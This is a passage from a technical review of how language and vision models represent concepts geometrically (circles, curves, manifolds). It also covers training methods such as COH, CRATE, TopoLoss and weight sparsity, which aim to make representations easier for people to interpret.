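where δ is the gap between them as a fraction of a year. The distance is close to 0 for 31 December and 1 January and reaches its maximum of 2 for dates half a year apart. The method finds the linear projection of the representations whose distances best match the ideal ones, and then scores the match on held-out examples. Repeating this with lines, clusters and other shapes shows which fits best.

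In the models' representations, calendar dates fitted a circle best, durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, and cities fitted a sphere. The results were similar across three model families, though the logarithmic spacing may come from the choice of test durations. The shape also depended on the question. When the model had to say who was born in spring, the same dates formed clusters instead of a circle.

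Adding noise to the date subspace lowered accuracy even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the models use information in the date subspace, but not that the circular arrangement itself matters. Different shapes often have similar scores, and the method can only compare shapes that someone has thought of.

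The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026) introduces in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, needs labels but no proposed shape. An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed quantity, such as a year z, from the representation x. The Manifold Probe also learns which function of the year to predict:

minimise the average of (f(z) − w·x − b)², plus penalties on large w and rough f

The function f must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect answer. The probe then finds more functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and computes the direction along which the model encodes each one. Together these trace the manifold.

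Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the United States. The method recovered a curve for release dates and a surface for locations. Adding vectors from the date curve to a title's representation moved the model's answer for the release year toward the target year, but this worked only partly and depended on the layer and the target year.

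The autoencoders in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) need no labels. They replace each dictionary direction with a quadratic function of the representation. For example, x₁² + x₂² equals 1 everywhere on the unit circle, so this one function can detect the whole circle, and x₁ and x₂ can serve as the axes for plotting it. In a small Qwen 3.5 model, functions that combined several directions reconstructed the representations better than functions of one direction. In one plot, uses of the word "drug" lie between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing what these functions measure changes the model's behaviour.

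### Straight-line steering can leave the curve

Knowing that a concept has one intrinsic dimension is not enough to predict the effect of an intervention. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a task with a known correct output. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the representations lay along a curve.

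They then tried to move the mean of the model's prediction from 300 to 500. Steering, a common method, adds a multiple of the difference between two averages, here those for 300 and 700. This moved the mean but also made the predicted distribution much wider. Following the curve through the intermediate averages kept the spread much closer to 100.

The geometry of a circle explains the difference. If two points on a circle are 120° apart, the midpoint of the straight line between them is only half a radius from the centre. When the points are closer together, the midpoint lies nearer the circle. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint between neighbouring days is at 90% of the radius. This may be why Bhalla and colleagues could steer smoothly between neighbouring concept averages, such as those for Wednesday and Thursday. Sarfati and colleagues note that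 their results cover only numerical tasks, where a continuous label is easy to define.

### Rotation can make every coordinate unreadable

Suppose that a two-dimensional representation stores an object's size a in one coordinate and its brightness b in the other. Rotating it by 45° gives the coordinates

(a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2

A two-dimensional representation might store an object's size in its first coordinate and its brightness in its second. After a 45-degree anticlockwise rotation, the first coordinate is 1.41 both for an object of size 3 and brightness 1 and for one of size 2 and brightness 0. Neither coordinate tracks a single property any more. Rotation preserves the dimension, so a penalty on dimension cannot favour the readable version.

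Modell's results show how much the choice of axes can matter. The Manifold Probe finds functions that are defined only up to a rotation, so Modell applied Varimax, a standard method that looks for axes on which most values are close to zero. This rotation left the subspace and its dimension unchanged, but afterwards the functions of time separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many functions of location picked out single US states.

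Autoencoders also do not produce a unique set of axes. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty. Those with similar penalties agreed by more than 90% on the overall space, but by only 15–50% on the individual functions.

Some layers do have preferred axes. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating its input changes what the network computes. The residual stream, the subject of most of these studies, has no such step. The objection also applies only to interpretation by coordinates. Someone who knew where the count curve was could still plot it or change the count after a rotation.

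### Fewer dimensions can force more overlap

Superposition is a more serious problem, because it can also obscure shapes and interfere with interventions. In superposition, a layer stores more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a small network that had to compress five properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the properties were always present, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

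The pentagon works only if properties seldom occur together. Its directions are 72° apart, so when one property is present with strength 1, reading along the two neighbouring directions gives 0.31 and reading along the other two gives −0.81. A ReLU with a slight negative shift removes these false signals. But if two properties that are not neighbours are both present, the reading is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent property between them, so someone reading the representation would pick the wrong property.

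Lowering the dimension increases this overlap. Suppose that a layer stores n uncorrelated properties of equal variance along directions of length 1. Then the participation ratio (PR) of the activations fixes the average squared cosine between pairs of directions:

average squared cosine = (n/PR − 1) / (n − 1)

With 1,000 properties and a participation ratio of 500, the average squared cosine between two properties' directions is 0.001, so a typical cosine is 0.03. If a regulariser cut the participation ratio to 50, the typical cosine would rise to 0.14. With 20 other properties present at strength 1 and random signs, the typical error in reading a property would grow from 0.14 to 0.62, compared with a true signal of 1.

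This overlap also makes it harder for sparse autoencoders to separate the properties. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised sparse autoencoder can recover a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace if k dictionary directions span that subspace, the reconstruction is accurate and every pair of dictionary directions has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For a curve like Haiku's, with k = 6, the limit is 0.09. If the dictionary matched the 1,000 directions in the example, even the typical cosine would exceed this limit at a participation ratio of 50.

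A network under such a penalty could instead drop some properties, as the toy network did when all of them were always present. The remaining representation might be easier to interpret but less useful for other tasks.

### One concept's manifold and the whole representation

Evidence that individual concepts lie on low-dimensional manifolds does not imply that the whole representation is, or should be, low-dimensional. Modell, and Bhalla and colleagues, both model a representation as a sum of points from many manifolds, one for each concept present in the input. Each manifold may fit in a few dimensions while the sums span all of the layer's dimensions. If 1,000 concepts each needed six separate dimensions, they would need 6,000. Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,096, so some of the concepts' subspaces would have to overlap.

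In Qwen 3.5, Dooms and colleagues found that five dimensions were enough to describe most of the functions their autoencoder learned, although they note that neural representations as a whole typically span all the available dimensions. The number was low partly because their method allowed each function to combine only a few directions. When they removed that limit, most functions used nearly every dimension.

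A penalty on the dimension of the whole layer would therefore push the concepts' subspaces closer together, which could make each concept harder to isolate. The clean result from deleting Haiku's count may be unusual, since Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace can normally hold other concepts too. They trusted the experiment because the count is active at almost every token, which makes it less likely to share its subspace. Deleting the subspace of a rarer concept could damage several others.

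Low total dimension makes a network easier to interpret when the network has only a few properties to store. A layer with three dimensions and three properties can be plotted in full, and the only difficulty is then choosing the axes. Language models have far more properties to store. The language-model studies here all examined models after ordinary training, so none tested whether a penalty on dimension would have made the same model easier or harder to interpret.

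## Can training produce geometry that people can read?

Some researchers change training to make representations easier to read. They usually constrain which inputs a coordinate responds to, how many coordinates are active at once, or which units sit next to each other. They seldom do it by lowering the dimension, and these constraints can raise the dimension as easily as lower it.

### Features that respond to neighbouring inputs

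The brain cells that track which way a mouse is facing are easy to interpret because each one responds to a single range of headings. *Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss called COH that trains artificial units to respond in a similar way.

We can write a layer's activations as a table with a row for each sample (say, a photograph) and a column for each feature (here, one coordinate), and we assume no entry is negative. Each row lists how strongly one sample activates every feature, and each column lists how strongly one feature responds to every sample. We can treat each list as a point, so the samples form one cloud of points and the features form another.

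COH has a locality term and a covering term. To compute the locality term for a feature, weight each sample by the square of its activation, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The weighted average of the samples is the feature's centre, and the term measures how far the samples lie from it:

spread of feature j = Σᵢ vᵢⱼ |rᵢ − centreⱼ|², with vᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ² / Σₖ Mₖⱼ²

where M is the table and rᵢ is the row for sample i. Suppose that the representations of the cup on its turntable lie on a circle of radius 1. A feature that fires equally for two photographs taken 20° apart has a spread of 0.03. One that fires equally for two photographs from opposite sides has a spread of 1. An L1 penalty, the usual way to encourage sparsity, adds up the activations and so treats these two features alike. COH also applies the rule to rows, so the features that one sample uses must lie close together in the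 cloud of features.

The covering term measures the distance from each sample to the centres of the features it uses, and from each feature's centre to the samples that use it. It is large when no feature describes a sample well or when a feature isn't needed to describe any sample. COH divides both terms by the squared average distance between points, so a network cannot lower them by shrinking all its activations.

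Gaukstad and colleagues prove that the two clouds have roughly the same shape if both terms are at most ε for every row and column. The proof also assumes that replacing points in one cloud by their centres in the other never increases distances, which was nearly true in the experiments. To compare shapes, topologists link all points closer than some distance. As that distance grows, clusters merge, while loops appear and later fill in. The theorem guarantees that a cluster or loop in one cloud has a counterpart in the other if it lasts over a wide enough range of distances. So if the samples form a circle, the features should too, with each feature covering an arc.

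At the values of ε reached in practice, this guarantee is too weak to ensure a circle. The definitions imply that a loop has to last over a range of 4√ε average distances for the theorem to cover it. The trained networks had an ε of about 0.15, which makes the required range 1.55, but the loop in a flat circle lasts for only 1.36. The theorem would start to apply to a flat circle at an ε of about 0.12. Gaukstad and colleagues did find matching circles in their experiments, though the theorem doesn't ensure them.

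### COH on rotated digits

For the main test, Gaukstad and colleagues trained autoencoders with 256 hidden features on images of the digit 6 rotated to 72 evenly spaced angles. They scored how narrowly each feature responded to the angle, from 0 if it fired equally at all angles to 1 if it fired at only one. They called features that scored above 0.5 "tuned". The table shows averages over five runs.

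| Training | Tuned features | Average score | Features active per image | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 43.8% | 0.46 | 53.3% | 0.012 |
| L1 penalty | 63.3% | 0.58 | 19.5% | 0.010 |
| COH | 100% | 0.88 | 33.2% | 0.011 |

The threshold is lenient, since a feature that fires evenly over a 217° arc would pass. But COH's average score of 0.88 corresponds to an arc of about 100°, so its advantage does not depend on the threshold. A badly chosen L1 strength does not explain the advantage either, because L1 produced between 43% and 68% tuned features across six strengths. COH also used more features per image than L1, so sparsity alone cannot explain the result.

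With two digits, 3 and 7, the results varied widely between runs. Over ten runs, COH tuned an average of 26.2% of the features, with a standard deviation of 26.7 points, while L1 tuned 35.3%. Some networks gave each digit its own circle, while others merged the 3s and 7s into one, which preserved the angle but lost the digit's identity. The coherence was about 0.16 in every run, so a low loss is not enough to determine which arrangement a network has learned.

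Adding a strong L1 penalty to COH solved this problem. The combination tuned 99.0% of the features, and 91.9% responded mainly to one digit, compared with 44.5% for COH alone. The reconstruction error rose from 0.009 to 0.014. Part of the improvement may come from L1, because the combination used an L1 penalty 20 times stronger than the L1 baseline did. In a separate comparison, L1 alone at half the combination's strength made 57% of the features respond mainly to one digit.

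### COH on words

Gaukstad and colleagues also trained a very small BERT model, with two transformer blocks and a vocabulary of 2,000 words. They applied COH to the embedding table, which has 256 entries per word. For comparison, they trained the same model with non-negative embeddings but no COH.

They then gave another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, the ten words that most strongly activated each feature and asked whether all ten shared a category. An average of 87.6 of the 256 features passed with COH, and none passed without it. One feature responded to "husband", "brother", "sister" and other family words, and another to units of measurement.

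The judge's standards seem uneven. It accepted a list that included "turned", "sold", "cut" and "defeated" as past action verbs, but rejected eight place names accompanied by "moving" and "located". A second measure, which doesn't use the judge, compares each feature's top 20 words with groups of neighbouring words in an ordinary model. On average, the overlap exceeded half for 77.4 features with COH and 1.0 without it. COH clearly changed the features, although this measure tests for almost exactly what COH trains for.

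Many of the readable features are also near-duplicates. In the one run that Gaukstad and colleagues list in full, 81 features passed, including 11 for numbers and eight for years. The features in these groups overlap heavily, so someone could tell that a word was a year but would have to combine several features to work out which year.

The BERT experiment has no sparsity baseline, so it does not show whether L1 would have produced similar categories. It also covered only the embedding table, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. It did not test whether changing a feature changes the model's predictions as its label suggests, so there is evidence that COH produces readable coordinates, but not that editing them has predictable effects.

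Like several penalties on dimension, COH has a loophole. A model can lower the loss by splitting its vocabulary into two distant clusters, such as verbs and all other words. COH divides its terms by the average distance, which this split increases. To prevent this, Gaukstad and colleagues also apply the loss within small neighbourhoods, each of 128 nearby words and the 32 features most active on them.

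COH has no term that lowers dimension, and narrower features can raise it. Suppose many features tile a circle, and each switches sharply on and off at the ends of its arc. The participation ratio is then about 5 for arcs of 100° and 17 for arcs of 30°, compared with 2 for a flat circle. Unlike a penalty on dimension, COH can favour readable coordinates over a rotated version of them.

### A transformer built from compression steps

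CRATE puts its constraints into the network's architecture and leaves the training loss unchanged. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, started from the coding-rate objective that separates and compresses classes. They applied it to the tokens of a single input, which in an image are small square patches, and replaced the labelled classes with learned subspaces:

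maximise R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ · (number of non-zero entries in Z)

Here R is the coding rate of all the tokens, and Rᶜ is the sum of their coding rates after projection onto each subspace. Rotating the tokens and subspaces together leaves both rates unchanged, so Yu and colleagues added the last term to align the representation with its coordinate axes.

Each layer of CRATE is meant to carry out one step of an iterative algorithm for optimising this objective, and each step has two parts.

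1. Compress the tokens by moving them in a direction that lowers Rᶜ. After some approximations, this operation takes the form of attention, except that one matrix produces the queries, keys and values.
2. Make the tokens sparse by rewriting each one as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary. This takes one step of a standard sparse-coding algorithm, ends in a ReLU and replaces the usual fully connected block.

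Ordinary training on a classification task then sets the subspaces and dictionaries. Yu and colleagues call the network a "white box" because the derivation gives each operation a purpose before training.

On ImageNet, a CRATE network with about 23 million weights reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer with 22 million. The gap was wider when each model had about 6 million weights, with CRATE at 66.7% and the standard transformer at 71.5%. Enlarging CRATE to 78 million weights raised its accuracy to only 71.3%.

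*Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CRATE-α, a version that improves more with size. It has a dictionary four times as wide, a separate dictionary for the output and a connection that carries the input past the block. In one comparison, these changes raised accuracy from 68.5% to 76.5%. The best version, pretrained on a larger set of images, reached 85.1%. With 16 × 16-pixel patches, the base-size CRATE-α reached 81.2%, compared with 84.0% for a standard base-size transformer.

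All three changes make the sparse-coding block more like the fully connected block of an ordinary transformer, which has the same fourfold width, two separate matrices and a bypass connection. Much of the gain came from moving back toward this standard design, though Yang and colleagues argue that CRATE-α keeps its mathematical interpretability.

### How readable is CRATE?

One test of CRATE is whether its features outline objects that nobody labelled during training. The longer version of the original paper, also called *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), describes networks trained only to classify about 14 million images. A method called MaskCut then extracted object outlines from their features for 5,000 new photographs.

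Yang and colleagues list an average precision for these outlines of 0.4 out of 100 for a standard transformer, 1.0 for CRATE and 1.4 for a large CRATE-α. CRATE's features seem to follow objects more closely, but scores this low mean very few of the outlines are accurate. The test also shows only that patches from the same object have similar features, which does not necessarily make individual coordinates interpretable.

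Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, built a CRATE language model about the size of GPT-2. They used automated scores of how well a short explanation predicts when a neuron (one unit in a hidden layer) fires. Their largest reported improvement over GPT-2 was 103%. Because the sparse activations are part of the model itself, reading them avoids the reconstruction error of a separately trained sparse autoencoder.

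### Do CRATE's layers compress their inputs?

Yu and colleagues checked the trained networks on ImageNet and found that both Rᶜ and the share of non-zero entries fell through most layers, and that training strengthened both effects. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* still describes each layer as consistently lowering both measures.

But Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, show that the attention step can do the opposite of what its derivation intends. Rᶜ is half the sum of the logarithms of certain eigenvalues λ, so compression should make these eigenvalues smaller. Near λ = 1,

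log λ ≈ (λ − 1) − (λ − 1)²/2

The attention step omits the contribution of the λ − 1 term and follows only the squared term, so it can lower the squared term while raising log λ. When λ rises from 1.5 to 2, for example, the squared term falls from −0.125 to −0.5, but log λ rises from 0.41 to 0.69. Hu and colleagues confirmed this with 12 attention layers that had random orthonormal matrices and no sparse-coding steps, finding that each layer increased Rᶜ.

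The term missing from the final layer formula appears earlier in the derivation, where Yu and colleagues multiply the tokens by a factor below 1 before adding the output of attention. If the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the whole space, this shrinkage is exactly the contribution of λ − 1.

A complete network can still compress its tokens, because the sparse-coding step also changes them. Hu and colleagues measured the combined objective in CRATE networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In untrained networks, it improved at most of the first nine of 12 layers, but during training it got worse at almost every layer. They suggest that the untrained network compresses too much and that training restores useful information. This fits poorly with Yu and colleagues' finding that training makes the layers better at compressing tokens and making them sparse, though the two groups used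 different datasets and Yu and colleagues measured compression and sparsity separately.

Hu and colleagues also compared four versions of the attention step.

| Attention step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the final formula | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| Sign reversed so that it compresses | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| Output matrix transposed | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| Output matrix learned freely | 86.67% | 62.40% |

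Correcting the sign helps considerably, which supports the compression objective. But the most accurate version, which Yu and colleagues used in practice, has a freely learned matrix that the derivation does not explain. CRATE's mathematical account is therefore a useful guide to its design, but it does not fully describe what the trained network does.

The objective is also only slightly useful as a regulariser. Adding it to the training loss raised the accuracy of the most accurate version by 0.12 percentage points on each dataset, or 12 test images out of 10,000. The largest gain was 1.13 points, for the least accurate version on CIFAR-100.

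### Other ways to constrain a network

Topological autoencoders are meant to make plots of the hidden vectors trustworthy. The loss in *Topological Autoencoders* (2019) compares the topology of the inputs with that of the hidden vectors, using the same method of linking points within a growing distance of each other. *Topological Autoencoders++* (2025) explains that this loss preserves the lengths of the links that change the topology. For example, if two clusters merge when a link of length 5 joins them, that link should have the same length in the hidden space. The later paper extends the method to capture loops as well.

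This makes the arrangement of the samples easier to read but doesn't constrain individual coordinates. COH instead makes the cloud of features match the cloud of samples, without requiring either to match the inputs.

Topographic networks place units on an imaginary sheet and train neighbouring units to have similar functions, as neighbouring neurons do in parts of the brain. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) do this with a loss term called TopoLoss, which they tested on image classifiers and small language models. They report more localised processing and lower dimensionality without a significant drop in performance.

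*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tested whether TopoLoss makes networks more interpretable. The researchers located circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour, by replacing activations and observing the effect. TopoLoss made the circuits more concentrated (effect size 0.95) but did not make individual neurons more specific to one class. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points.

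The two outcomes differ because moving similar units next to each other makes a group of units easier to find but can leave every unit's response unchanged. If TopoLoss also lowered the dimension in these networks, as Deb and colleagues found in theirs, lower dimension did not make single neurons easier to interpret.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) constrained the connections between units by forcing most weights to be zero during training, then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's units while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

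A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This supports the claim that sparsity makes the network's computation easier to follow, at least for small models and simple tasks.

Sparse weights are different from low-rank weights. A 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has only 1,000 non-zero entries out of a million, but it preserves all 1,000 dimensions of its input. A matrix filled with ones reduces every input to a single dimension, although none of its entries are zero. In weight-sparse transformers, each unit has few connections, so researchers have fewer paths to trace, even if the representation uses many dimensions.

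### What does readability cost?

The table compares the methods. The costs come from different models and tasks, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | What it constrains | What became easier to read | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| COH | Which inputs each coordinate responds to | Angles and word categories | 0.9 points of accuracy in the word model |
| CRATE | The form of each layer | Object outlines and neuron activity | 1.6 points on ImageNet at 22–23 million weights |
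| Topological autoencoders | Lengths of important links between samples | The layout of the hidden vectors | Extra calculation for every batch |
| TopoLoss | The positions of units with similar functions | The location of circuits | 1.6 points of accuracy |
| Weight-sparse transformers | The number of non-zero weights | Circuits and some single weights | Reduced language ability |

COH is compared with non-negative embeddings alone. Accuracy is only 0.5 points lower than with ordinary embeddings, and both differences are too small to matter in most uses of such a model. Sparse and ordinary transformers are compared at the same pretraining loss, without accounting for how much computation each needed to reach it.

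Performance could suffer more in bigger models or on harder tasks. In Yang and colleagues' language experiment, CRATE-α had a validation loss of 3.14 (a perplexity of about 23), compared with 2.85 (about 17) for a similarly sized GPT-2, although CRATE-α had completed only 55% of its planned training.

COH roughly doubled the training time of the word model, from 1.87 to 3.68 seconds per pass through the data. With batches of 1,024 samples, applying the full loss to a layer with 4,096 features would take 64 times as much calculation as applying it to one with 256. Sampling a subset of the features, as the neighbourhood version of COH already does, would reduce the amount of calculation.
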